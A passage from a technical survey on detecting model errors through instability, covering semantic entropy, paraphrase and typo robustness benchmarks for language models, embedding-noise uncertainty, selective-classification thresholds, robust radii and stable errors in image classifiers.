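The standard version calculates $p_c$ by adding up the model's length-adjusted probabilities for the answers in each group, then rescaling the totals so they sum to one. A simpler "discrete" version uses the fraction of samples in each group. It needs only the text of the answers, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it worked about as well.

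If all ten answers mean the same thing, there is one group with a share of 1. Since $\ln 1=0$, the entropy is 0. If six answers share one meaning, three share another and one stands alone, the discrete calculation is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.31+0.36+0.23=0.90.$$

Semantic entropy is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. For ten sampled answers, it reaches its maximum of about 2.30 nats when all ten have different meanings. If answers were not grouped by meaning, ten different phrasings of "Paris" would get the same score. Over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed without regard to meaning.

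The score describes the spread of the model's answers to a question, not any single answer. In the 6/3/1 example, it is 0.90 whether the answer being judged is one of the six that agree or the one that stands alone. Someone judging a particular answer should also count the samples that disagree with it, which would be four in the first case and nine in the second.

Sampling settings can exclude less likely answers. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 with nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach 90% of the probability. If one token has a probability of 95%, this method always picks it, and an alternative with the remaining 5% never appears, however many samples one draws.

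The grouping step can merge answers that differ or separate answers that agree. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by the Oxford group behind the method, gives an example of each. For a question about which organ encephalitis inflames, the system grouped "brain" with "central nervous system", although only the first is right, and this hid a real disagreement. For a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the system put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in separate groups, so a correct answer looked uncertain.

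Long answers need an extra stage, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues split the text into single claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions. Even for short answers, OATML estimates that the method takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

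Semantic entropy is designed to detect what its inventors call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Its inventors exclude errors that a model repeats because its training data contained a misconception, and errors from systematically faulty reasoning. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024). If a model gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples, which is called a self-consistent error, the semantic entropy is 0, the same as if it had given the right answer ten times.

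### Rewording the question

Surface edits and paraphrases change the input, and testers usually combine them with greedy decoding so that random sampling does not also vary the answer. These tests require only the ability to send prompts and read replies.

A model's average accuracy can stay nearly the same while many of its individual answers change. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. Paraphrasing the questions typically shifted accuracy by no more than five percentage points. Yet for up to 23% of questions, the majority verdict across the paraphrases differed from the verdict on the original wording, and up to 47% of the sets of equivalent questions produced conflicting results. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 2.3 points when the researchers took the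 majority verdict across wordings, but the verdict changed for 21.8% of the questions. Some answers changed between wrong and a refusal, while others changed between right and wrong, with gains on some questions offsetting losses on others.

A model can answer consistently across paraphrases and still be inaccurate. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with their answers to five paraphrases of each question. Several models were highly consistent but often had low accuracy.

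### Brittlebench

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, ran the broadest of these tests. They altered the questions in existing benchmarks in four ways:

- Word-level edits add typos or extra spaces, split or merge words, or delete common words such as "of".
- Padding puts spaces, quotation marks or blank lines before and after the prompt.
- Prompt augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement.
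- Paraphrasing rewrites the question with different words or a different sentence structure.

The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, for the most damaging change in each group.

| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
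| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The two commercial frontier models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, were about as sensitive to word-level edits as the open models, but padding hurt them much less. Typos reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 74.0% to 64.7% in a severe test that gave each word a 50% chance of alteration. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its results may understate what the model can do. Random runs of extra spaces were the most damaging edit for Claude Opus 4.5, lowering its accuracy from 78.6% to 72.2%. Letting Claude reason step by step before answering raised its accuracy, but the average loss from the most damaging word-level edits fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

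Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt caused the largest loss in the table, cutting the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 43.5% to 21.9%. When the prompt also contained a few worked examples, the same padding cut accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. Random guessing would score higher than 10.7%, so many of the replies probably failed to name an option in the required form, which is a different fault from switching to a wrong answer. A similar problem arose in programming tasks, where models copied stray spaces from the prompt into their code, so that "number" became "numbe r" and the program would not run.

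Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the form of the prompt. They score each reply as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and split the variance of these scores in two:

$$\text{total variance}=V_{\text{item}}+V_{\text{prompt}}.$$

$V_{\text{item}}$ measures how much the questions differ in average score. $V_{\text{prompt}}$ measures how much the score for one question varies across its versions. Suppose a model gets one question right in all four versions and another right in two of four. The average scores are 1 and 0.5, so $V_{\text{item}}$ is 0.0625. The variance across versions is 0 for the first question and 0.25 for the second, so $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is their average, 0.125. The form of the prompt therefore accounts for two thirds of the total variance.

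In the tests, this share was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These are upper limits, because each version was run only once and some of the variation may be random. The measure also does not detect stable errors, because a question that the model gets wrong in every version adds nothing to $V_{\text{prompt}}$, just like one that it always gets right.

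### When the paraphrase is at fault

A paraphrase that changes a question's meaning can make a correct answer look fragile. Suppose someone asks a model for the longest river in the United States, and it correctly answers "the Missouri". When the paraphrase replaces "longest" with "biggest", the model answers "the Mississippi", which carries more water. Both answers are right, but a test that requires them to match would count the first as fragile. This is a flaw in the test, as it is when a change to a picture is large enough to alter its true label.

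Careful checks make such cases rarer. For *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write paraphrases and discarded any that overlapped too closely with the original wording. They kept a remaining pair only if a language model classified both versions as requests for exactly the same information and a separate entailment model classified each as implying the other. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 of the pairs and agreed with the result for 92% to 98% of them, depending on the question set.

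Even a low rate of faulty paraphrases can make stable answers look fragile. Suppose 3% of the paraphrases that pass the checks change the question, independently of one another. With seven paraphrases per question, about 19% of questions would have at least one faulty version. If a single changed answer counts as fragile, up to 19% of otherwise stable correct answers could be wrongly flagged. Requiring the answer to change under at least three of the seven paraphrases would reduce that to fewer than one in a thousand, but would also miss answers that depend on a particular wording. When only one paraphrase changes the answer, the simplest check is to read that paraphrase.

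Surface edits can cause the same problem. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions with typos, deleted words, or merged or split words, and it found only five that had lost crucial information. The errors in those five involved terms such as "greater than" and small relational words such as "of" and "to", as in the example of the falling price. Romanou and colleagues also reported that the original and edited questions had very similar embeddings on average, but this is weaker evidence because deleting one small word may hardly change an embedding even when it changes the answer.

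Paraphrasing can also produce false stability. "When did the team win the championship?" has no single answer unless the team and championship are known. A language model that rewrites the question may settle on one reading, and the answers will then all agree. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, using a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and AQuA, a set of ambiguous and unambiguous questions about photographs. They scored each question by how much the answers to its altered versions disagreed, and used AUROC to measure how well this score separated ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones, not wrong answers from right ones. The AUROC was 0.708 when they altered only a few influential words, without interpreting the question, and 0.637 when a language model paraphrased it. Repeated sampling of the unaltered question scored 0.644, so paraphrasing did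 no better than leaving the question unchanged.

This result comes from one small model on one set of questions, but a second comparison supports it. Chen and colleagues wrote fixed rules for small edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym or expanding "Who's" to "Who is". On all four question sets they tried, the AUROC for detection was 0.013 to 0.040 higher when a program applied the rules mechanically than when a language model applied them. Mechanical edits have their own risk, because a program that does not interpret the question cannot detect when a synonym has changed its meaning.

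Both kinds of edit miss some ambiguities. In tests of a larger model with the mechanical rules, the detector missed 164 ambiguous questions, 154 of which depended on what a word such as "it" or "this" referred to. In many of these cases, the model seems to have treated the word as referring to the same object regardless of the wording.

Language models may also write paraphrases that are easier to answer than the originals. Romanou and colleagues suggest this may be why paraphrasing did so little harm in most of their tests. The small losses in the last column of their results are therefore weak evidence that rewording by people would do equally little harm.

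### Added context

Adding context changes the text before or after a question but not the question itself. Some added context, such as a persona, should not affect the answer. In *Brittlebench*, adding a persona lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about one percentage point but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 43.5% to 28.7%.

Other additions carry information. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that followed a model's answer with "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong", each combined with a rewording of the question. Being told that an answer is wrong, or being shown a document that contradicts it, is some evidence that it is wrong, so changing the answer may be reasonable. A change is a sign of weakness only if the added text gave no good reason for it. When a follow-up also rewords the question, either the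 challenge or the rewording could have caused the change, and testing them separately would show which did.

### Noise on the embeddings

A token's embedding is a list of numbers, so it can be changed slightly, much as an image can. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such changes to find where a model's reasoning is uncertain. The method keeps the question and finished response fixed, adds a little random noise to the embeddings of all their tokens, and recomputes the probability of each token in the response. It does this 20 times, then scores each token by the variance of its log probability.

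They also use a deliberate version, similar to the fast gradient sign method for images. It shifts every embedding value by 0.0001 in the direction that makes the whole response less probable and scores each token by how far its log-probability falls. This takes one backward and one forward pass. In their timing test with Llama 3.1 8B, it added 0.28 seconds to a response that took about 12.8 seconds to generate.

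One example is a puzzle about football players who swap positions. Alice is right midfielder and trades places with Claire, so Claire should become right midfielder, but the model wrote "left". When noise was added to the embeddings, the probability of "left" fell from 0.773 to 0.696 and that of "right" rose from 0.222 to 0.295. Later in the response, the model began a sentence with "At", which had a probability of only 0.252 but barely changed with noise, falling to 0.248. The model could equally well have begun with "After" or "Now", so the low probability reflected a choice of phrasing and not doubt about the puzzle. Of the two words, the mistaken "left" was more sensitive to noise, even though its original probability was much higher.

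The example also contains a stable error. When Wen and colleagues regenerated the concluding sentence, with and without noise, every version they printed still put Claire at left midfielder. The conclusion followed from an earlier mistake in the text they held fixed. A token may therefore be stable only because it is consistent with an earlier mistake.

To test the method more widely, Wen and colleagues collected 300 faulty responses to mathematics problems and 300 to logic puzzles from each of three models. They treated each sentence as a step and looked for the first wrong one. The deliberate version ranked that step among the most sensitive 10% in 34% to 45% of responses. It reached 45% for the Llama model on mathematics, compared with 19% when the researchers ranked steps by their least probable token. This narrows the search considerably, but a reader who checked only the flagged steps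 would still miss the first mistake more than half the time.

The method can also find fragile correct steps. For responses without a wrong step, Wen and colleagues regenerated each flagged step ten times and recorded how often an error appeared. For Llama on mathematics, the riskiest step among the top 10% went wrong in an average of 31% of regenerations, compared with 22% when they chose steps by token probability.

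Embedding noise was much less useful for factual claims. On biographies of celebrities, its AUROC for false claims was between 0.58 and 0.68, while a method based on repeated sampling reached 0.78 to 0.89. Wen and colleagues suggest that an invented fact may depend little on the preceding text, so disturbing that text does not expose it. The embedding-noise scores also rank steps within one response and may not be comparable between responses, so users cannot rely on a single cut-off to decide which answers to trust. The method needs the model's embeddings, and the deliberate version also needs its gradients, so users of closed commercial models cannot apply it.

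## Using instability to flag probable errors

A user who flags answers by their stability accepts those above a threshold and refers the rest to a person. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) describes the aim as reducing the error rate among the accepted answers to the desired level.

### Setting the threshold

The procedure is the same for an image classifier and a language model.

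1. Compute the stability score for each answer in a labelled set that the model did not train on.
2. Choose a threshold at which the accepted answers contain few enough errors, or at which the number of referred answers is small enough for people to check.
3. Compute the score for each new answer, then accept it or refer it.

When Yan and Weng use the robust radius as the score, they treat an answer as correct if its radius is at least the threshold $\tau$ and as an error otherwise. The threshold therefore also defines a fragile answer as one that some input change smaller than $\tau$ can alter.

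Step 2 needs labels, and a small labelled set can give a misleading error rate. Suppose a threshold accepts 500 labelled answers, of which five are wrong. The observed error rate is 1%, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.1% at 95% confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends a large enough labelled set and a cautious threshold based on confidence bounds. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) suggests resampling the labelled data many times and recomputing the threshold each time to see how much it varies with the examples. Someone who tries many thresholds and keeps the best also needs a second labelled set to test it, because it may have done well on the first by chance.

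Scores from repeated sampling are coarser than radii. All answers on which every sample agrees get the same score, so a threshold must either flag them all or accept them all. A user who accepts them also accepts every stable error among them.

### The radius against softmax confidence

A stability test takes extra computation, so it is worth running only if it finds errors better than softmax confidence, which the classifier already computes. Yan and Weng compared the two scores on the same networks, all trained with their Radius Aware Training (RAT) method. The last two columns give the share of correct answers that a threshold flags when it is set to catch 95% of the errors.

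| Images and network | AUROC, radius | AUROC, softmax | Correct answers flagged, radius | Correct answers flagged, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28 | 0.9585 | 0.9373 | 13.7% | 33.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 0.9480 | 0.9412 | 16.6% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28 | 0.8928 | 0.8935 | 34.3% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 0.8635 | 0.8693 | 43.8% | 44.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.8465 | 0.8679 | 53.1% | 47.4% |

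The radius was better on CIFAR-10 (ten classes), the two scores were about equal on CIFAR-100 (100 classes), and softmax was better on ImageNet (1,000 classes). The datasets also differ in image size and in how often the networks are wrong, so the number of classes may not explain the change. The 33.8% in the first row is uncertain because it varied by about 20 percentage points between three random splits of the data.

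The advantage on CIFAR-10 does not depend on the special training. With ordinary training, WRN-28 had an AUROC of 0.9261 using the radius and 0.8980 using softmax. On ImageNet, however, the radius had an AUROC of 0.8465, lower than even the 0.8644 for the softmax confidence of an ordinary network.

These figures imply very different workloads for the person who labels the referred images. Per 1,000 images, the CIFAR-10 WRN-28 network makes 24 errors, and a radius threshold that catches 95% of them refers about 156 images in all. The ImageNet network makes 227 errors, and a radius threshold that catches 95% of them refers about 626 images, so the person labels most of them.

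### Thresholds do not carry over between models

Two networks can rank their errors equally well but need very different thresholds for flagging them. Yan and Weng trained ResNet18 networks in three ways, including adversarial training, which replaces each training image with a slightly altered copy that increases the network's loss, and a reversed version, which uses a copy altered to reduce the loss.

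| Training | Median radius, correct answers (×10⁻⁴) | Median radius, wrong answers (×10⁻⁴) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.91 | 1.67 | 0.8293 |
| Adversarial | 33.38 | 4.91 | 0.8249 |
| Reversed | 2.49 | 0.45 | 0.8246 |

A threshold of 4 × 10⁻⁴ falls between the two medians for the ordinary network. For the adversarially trained network, it is below the median for wrong answers, so more than half of the errors would go unflagged. For the reversed network, it is above the median for correct answers, so it would flag more than half of them. Anyone who retrains a model therefore has to set the threshold again, even if the AUROC has not changed.

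Yan and Weng say the AUROC stayed flat because adversarial training treats correct and misclassified images alike and enlarges the radius of both. But on a different network, WRN-28, adversarial training raised the AUROC from 0.9261 to 0.9548, and the reversed version raised it to 0.9503. Their explanation does not account for these gains, and they offer no other. Whether adversarial training helps error detection seems to depend on the network and the rest of the training procedure.

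### Training errors towards the boundary

RAT applies adversarial training to some images and the reversed version to others. If the network classifies a training image correctly, RAT looks for a small change that increases the loss and trains on the result. This pushes the decision boundary away from the image. If the network misclassifies the image, RAT looks for a small change that reduces the loss and trains on that instead. The network then pays little for a mistake that lies close to the right region, but still pays for one that lies far from it. The intended result is that the remaining errors have small radii. In symbols, the added loss for an image $x$ with label $y$ is

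$$L_{\text{RAT}}=\begin{cases}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \ell(x',y) & \text{if the network is right about } x,\\[4pt] \min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \ell(x',y) & \text{if it is wrong,}\end{cases}$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss and $\epsilon$ is 0.001. Yan and Weng find $x'$ with the fast gradient sign method and add $L_{\text{RAT}}$ to the ordinary loss on the unaltered image.

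On WRN-28, RAT reached an AUROC of 0.9585, compared with 0.9548 for plain adversarial training. That difference is about the size of the variation between runs, so adversarial training alone gave most of the gain over ordinary training. RAT's special treatment of errors may add little because a network gets few of its training images wrong late in training.

The RAT recipe also includes mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and may have contributed to the gains. On WRN-28, mixup alone raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.8980 to 0.9341, close to RAT's 0.9373. On ResNet110, however, mixup alone lowered it from 0.9238 to 0.8987, while RAT raised it to 0.9412, so mixup cannot explain every gain.

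RAT did little harm to accuracy. WRN-28 stayed practically unchanged at 97.6% on CIFAR-10, and ResNet110 lost 0.7 percentage points. RAT needs no extra data, whereas OpenMix, a rival training method with a similar AUROC on WRN-28, used 300,000 additional images. On ImageNet, RAT with softmax confidence had a slightly higher AUROC than the ordinary network (0.8679 against 0.8644), but catching 95% of errors meant flagging 47.4% of the correct answers, compared with 46.0% for the ordinary network.

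### What instability adds to confidence

The disappointing ImageNet result fits a broader comparison in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026), which tested whether mild, everyday changes to a picture reveal errors that softmax confidence misses. The six changes were a two-degree rotation, small adjustments to brightness and to contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. The consistency score combines the share of the six that left the predicted label the same with the average change in confidence.

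Softmax confidence flagged errors better than the consistency score in every family of networks. For convolutional networks with a newly trained final layer, the average AUROC over four sets of images was 0.876 for softmax, 0.819 for the consistency score, and 0.700 for the share of unchanged labels alone. The gap between softmax and the consistency score narrowed to 0.016 for networks trained from start to finish on CIFAR-10, but the consistency score did better in only 3 of 42 runs. The consistency score also took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

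Kalita and Singh explain this with a short argument about logits. The label can change only if the perturbation closes the logit margin, by lowering the top logit, raising a rival's, or both. If $\gamma$ is the margin and $\Delta$ is the list of changes in the logits, a changed label therefore implies

$$\gamma\le\sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2.$$

The classifier's output for the original picture already contains $\gamma$, so a perturbation test can add information about correctness only through $\Delta$. It does so only if the logits tend to move differently for wrong answers than for right answers with the same original logits. Kalita and Singh compared answers with similar margins and found that the size of the movement separated wrong from right with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing.

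The same inequality lets a user predict stability from the margin without running the six tests on each new picture. The user runs them once on a set of unlabelled pictures, records the largest value of $\sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$ for each, and finds a level that about 95% of the pictures stay below. If new pictures come from the same source, at most 5% of them will both have a margin above that level and change label under one of the tests. This guarantee held in all 84 runs, but it limits label changes, not errors.

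Kalita and Singh's result is compatible with the CIFAR-10 results for the radius, because mild changes, such as random noise, seldom point towards the nearest boundary, while an attack is designed to reach it. Two answers with equal margins can have very different radii if the logits change quickly around one picture and slowly around the other. Among answers with a softmax confidence of at least 0.90, the share of unchanged labels in Kalita and Singh's tests had an AUROC of 0.508, whereas Yan and Weng found that the radius lost less of its power on confident answers than the other scores did.

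Mild changes were more useful when something had distorted the classifier's confidence. Kalita and Singh found that consistency detected errors better than the logit margin on pictures corrupted by noise, but the gain did not carry over to kinds of corruption absent from the detector's training data. Consistency also distinguished attacked pictures from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, while softmax scored 0.37 because the attacked pictures usually had higher confidence. An attacker who knows about the test can look for an attack that passes it, but such attacks succeed much less often.

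Someone who has already computed answers for several altered copies of an input may do better to average the class probabilities than to count disagreements. Kalita and Singh averaged them over mirrored and slightly shifted copies and used the result as the confidence. This raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939 on the networks trained from start to finish on CIFAR-10, but made no difference on a separate group of 13 networks.

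### Fragile answers and overconfidence

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked whether fragile answers are worse calibrated than stable ones in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*. They attacked every test picture in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, then divided the pictures into ten equal groups by the size of the change needed to alter the answer.

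Accuracy and confidence both rose from the most fragile group to the most stable one. Confidence was above accuracy in all ten groups, and the gap was generally widest among the fragile answers and close to zero among the most stable. On ImageNet, however, the most fragile group was fairly well calibrated, which Qin and colleagues suggest may be because the larger training set reduced overfitting. Five networks trained separately in the same way also gave less consistent probabilities for fragile answers.

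So a fragile answer is usually less likely to be correct than its softmax confidence implies. Fragility may still add no information beyond confidence, because fragile answers have lower confidence on average, and confidence may overstate accuracy more when it is low. Testing this would require comparing fragile and stable answers with equal confidence, much as Kalita and Singh compared answers with equal margins.

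Qin and colleagues used the pattern to improve training. Their method lowers the target probability for the correct class, normally 1, for groups of easily attacked images. After each pass through the data, it adjusts the target according to how overconfident the network is on held-out images from the same group. They sorted answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the average gap fell from 2.49 percentage points to 0.64. Temperature scaling, which only divides all the logits by one constant, reduced it to 0.80. The benefit was larger on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the gap for another network fell from 16.7 points to 6.4.

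### How many flagged answers are wrong

The share of flagged answers that are false alarms depends on how stable the errors are as well as how rare they are. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and gets 900 right. Under a stated set of perturbations, 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones are stable. A second model gets 950 of 1,000 right, and 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones are stable. With either model, the user refers every fragile answer for review and accepts every stable one.

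| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers flagged | 90 | 95 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 70 | 20 |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 70 of 160 (44%) | 20 of 115 (17%) |
| Errors among accepted answers | 30 of 840 (3.6%) | 30 of 885 (3.4%) |
| Share of all errors that pass | 30% | 60% |

The second model makes half as many errors, but its accepted answers are hardly more reliable, because the errors that disappeared were all fragile and the test would have flagged them anyway. Reviewing flagged answers is also less productive, since roughly one in six of the second model's is wrong, compared with one in every two or three of the first model's.

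Two changes contribute to this. If $e$ is the error rate, $t$ the share of errors that are fragile and $u$ the share of right answers that are fragile, then the share of flagged answers that are wrong is

$$\frac{et}{et+(1-e)u}.$$

If 70% of the second model's errors had remained fragile, the test would have flagged 35 errors and 95 right answers, and 27% of the flagged answers would have been wrong. The percentage therefore falls from 44% to 27% because the second model makes fewer errors, and then to 17% because a larger proportion of its errors are stable. The larger proportion of stable errors also lowers the AUROC of this stable-or-fragile test from 0.80 to 0.65.

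As language models get larger, stable errors seem to make up a growing share of their mistakes. A referral rule that worked for one model may therefore catch far fewer errors after a better model replaces it, and a drop in flagged errors does not prove that fewer errors are getting through.

### When the data shift

A threshold can also stop working when the inputs change but the model doesn't. Suppose fog halves the radius of every answer a model gives on images from a roadside camera. The ranking is unaffected, so the AUROC stays the same if the same answers are still right. But the old threshold now acts like one twice as high and flags many more right answers. A shift that enlarged the radii would let more errors pass instead.

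For this reason, a good ranking on shifted data does not show that an old threshold is safe. Yan and Weng tuned their method on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, then tested it on 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. For every kind, it had a higher AUROC than the other scores and flagged fewer correct answers when catching 95% of errors. The second measure requires a new threshold for each test, chosen using labels that a user facing an unexpected shift would not have.

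A change in how common each class is can raise the overall error rate even if nothing else changes. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) proves that the error rate among accepted cases of each class stays the same under such a shift, as long as the cases within each class look the same as before. But suppose a classifier is wrong about 1% of the accepted scans from healthy patients and 10% of those from sick patients. Its overall error rate on accepted scans is 1.9% if a tenth of them come from sick patients, and 5.5% if half do.

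Kalita and Singh found a case of this kind in OCTMNIST, a set of small retinal scans. Healthy eyes make up 47% of its training and validation scans but a quarter of its test scans, which are divided equally among four classes. The convolutional networks classified only 62% to 65% of the test scans correctly, yet on average 91% to 93% of the mild perturbations left their predictions unchanged. Correcting the networks' outputs for the new class proportions closed about 40% of the gap between consistency and accuracy, so the change in proportions explained only part of that gap.

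A user can detect some shifts without labels. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calculates how much the share of accepted answers should vary on familiar data and treats a value outside that range as a sign that the data have shifted. This method would detect the fog, but it would miss a shift that turned stable correct answers into stable errors, because the share accepted would not change. To find those errors, the user needs labels for a sample of the accepted answers as well as for the referred ones. If 300 randomly chosen accepted answers contain no errors, the error rate among accepted answers is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

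### Perturbing the model instead of the input

Some problems with small or shifted data arise because the model has learned slightly wrong probabilities. In *Robustness quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) test for this directly by changing the model's probabilities but not the input. Their score measures how wrong those probabilities could be without changing the model's answer, regardless of how wrong they actually are.

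The method applies to generative classifiers, which estimate how probable each class and set of features are together. If $p$ is the learned distribution, the test mixes in a fraction $\epsilon$ of any other distribution $p^*$, giving $(1-\epsilon)p+\epsilon p^*$. The score is the smallest $\epsilon$ for which some choice of $p^*$ changes the answer. The most damaging choice puts all its probability on the rival class with the same features, which leads to a simple formula:

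$$\epsilon_{\text{glob}}=\frac{d}{1+d},$$

where $d$ is the joint probability of the top class and the observed features minus that of the runner-up. Suppose there are two classes, with joint probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02. Then $d$ is 0.04 and the score is about 0.038. For a rarer set of features, the joint probabilities might be 0.006 and 0.002. The classifier is 75% confident in both cases, but the second score is only about 0.004. A small error in the learned distribution matters more where the model expects to see few cases.

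Detavernier and De Bock first tried this on synthetic data with a naive Bayes classifier, which assumes that features are independent within each class. They used training sets of 25 to 100 examples and varied how much the training data differed from the test data. The usual uncertainty scores became worse at picking out errors as the training sets shrank and the difference grew. The robustness scores remained about as good at picking out errors, except with the least data and the largest difference.

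The results on real data were more mixed. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, used 14 public datasets. To compare scores, they rejected more and more of the suspect answers and averaged the accuracy of those that remained. They added a local score, which perturbs each of the classifier's component probabilities separately. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) shows that computing such a score means finding where a steadily falling function reaches zero. With naive Bayes, the local score was the best of eight on 6 of the 14 datasets. With 50 training examples and a fifth of the feature values corrupted, it was best on 9. The simple formula above was seldom competitive.

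Ranking answers by a weighted average of the local score and an uncertainty score did better than either score alone on 4 of the 14 datasets, matched the better score on another 4, and did worse than it on the remaining 6. Combining them is therefore not a safe default without labelled data to check the result.

These experiments used tables of discrete features rather than images. Detavernier and De Bock regard image classification as a promising next step because shifts are so common there. In *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, Lassance and De Bock (2026) have since proposed a version that works with features of any type and with any classifier that estimates class probabilities directly from the input, as ordinary image networks do.

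## Stable errors in image classifiers

An image classifier can be stably wrong because it does not use the part of the picture that shows the correct answer. Suppose a classifier tells cows from camels by the colour of the ground, which works for nearly all its training photographs. It labels a cow on a beach "camel". No slight change to the pixel values turns the sand into grass, so the label stays the same and passes a stability test.

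### Too sensitive and too invariant

In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues divided the errors that classifiers make on altered images into two kinds. A classifier is too sensitive if its answer changes when the true class does not, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the true class changes. The same wrong answer can be either kind, depending on the starting image. Suppose a network labels a handwritten 3 as an 8. If someone made the image by slightly altering another 3 that the network had labelled correctly, the network was too sensitive. If they made it by altering an 8, the network was too invariant, and the image is called an invariance-based adversarial example.

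To find out how much of an image a classifier ignores, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards. It turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image contains, from which it can rebuild the image exactly. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the logits, and the rest have no effect on the label. They combined the logits of one image with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The picture it produced looked like the second image, but the network gave it the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first.

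The classifier was about as accurate as ResNet18, a common design, with an error rate on ImageNet of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. The researchers also searched for such images with ResNet152, an ordinary network that cannot run backwards, and found the same failure, although the logits matched only approximately.

Two images with identical logits have the same softmax confidence and the same logit margin, so neither score can distinguish the wrong label from the correct one. Their robust radii might still differ, because the logits could change faster around one image than around the other.

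A simpler example shows that the radius can be identical too. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) used points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. Their classifier had to tell which sphere a point was on, but it used only 490 of the 500 coordinates. It was still right almost every time, because the other ten usually account for only about 2% of a point's squared distance from the centre.

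Increasing the ten unused coordinates of a typical point on the inner sphere until it reaches the outer sphere takes a change of length 0.70. This changes the true class, but the classifier still outputs "inner" because the 490 coordinates it uses are the same. For the same reason, the new point is as far from the decision boundary as the old one, about 0.15. The correct answer and the error have equal robust radii, so no test based on the radius can tell them apart.

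Jacobsen and colleagues' 2018 paper attributes much of this invariance to cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers. Mutual information, written $I(a;b)$, measures how much knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. If $y$ is the label, $x$ the image, $z_s$ the logits and $z_n$ the numbers that do not affect the answer, then

$$I(y;x)=I(y;z_s)+I(y;z_n\mid z_s).$$

Cross-entropy training increases the first term on the right, which is the information about the label in the logits. It does not directly change the second, which is the information about the label that the classifier leaves unused. If green ground already predicts "cow" in every training photograph, the network gains nothing by also learning to recognise horns. To fix this, the researchers trained a second classifier to predict the label from $z_n$, while training the main network to make that prediction fail.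 This moves information about the label out of $z_n$ and into the logits.

### How training for stability can make this worse

Training for stability moves the decision boundary away from the training examples, which can move it away from where the true class changes. Suppose a classifier sorts metal rods by length, and a rod counts as long if it measures at least 5.0 cm. By chance, the training set contains no rods between 4.8 and 7.2 cm. A boundary anywhere in this gap classifies every training example correctly, but the most stable boundary is in the middle, at 6.0 cm.

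| Rod | True class | Answer | Robust radius | Distance to the true class change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 cm | short | short | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 5.1 cm | long | short | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 6.3 cm | long | long | 0.3 | 1.3 |

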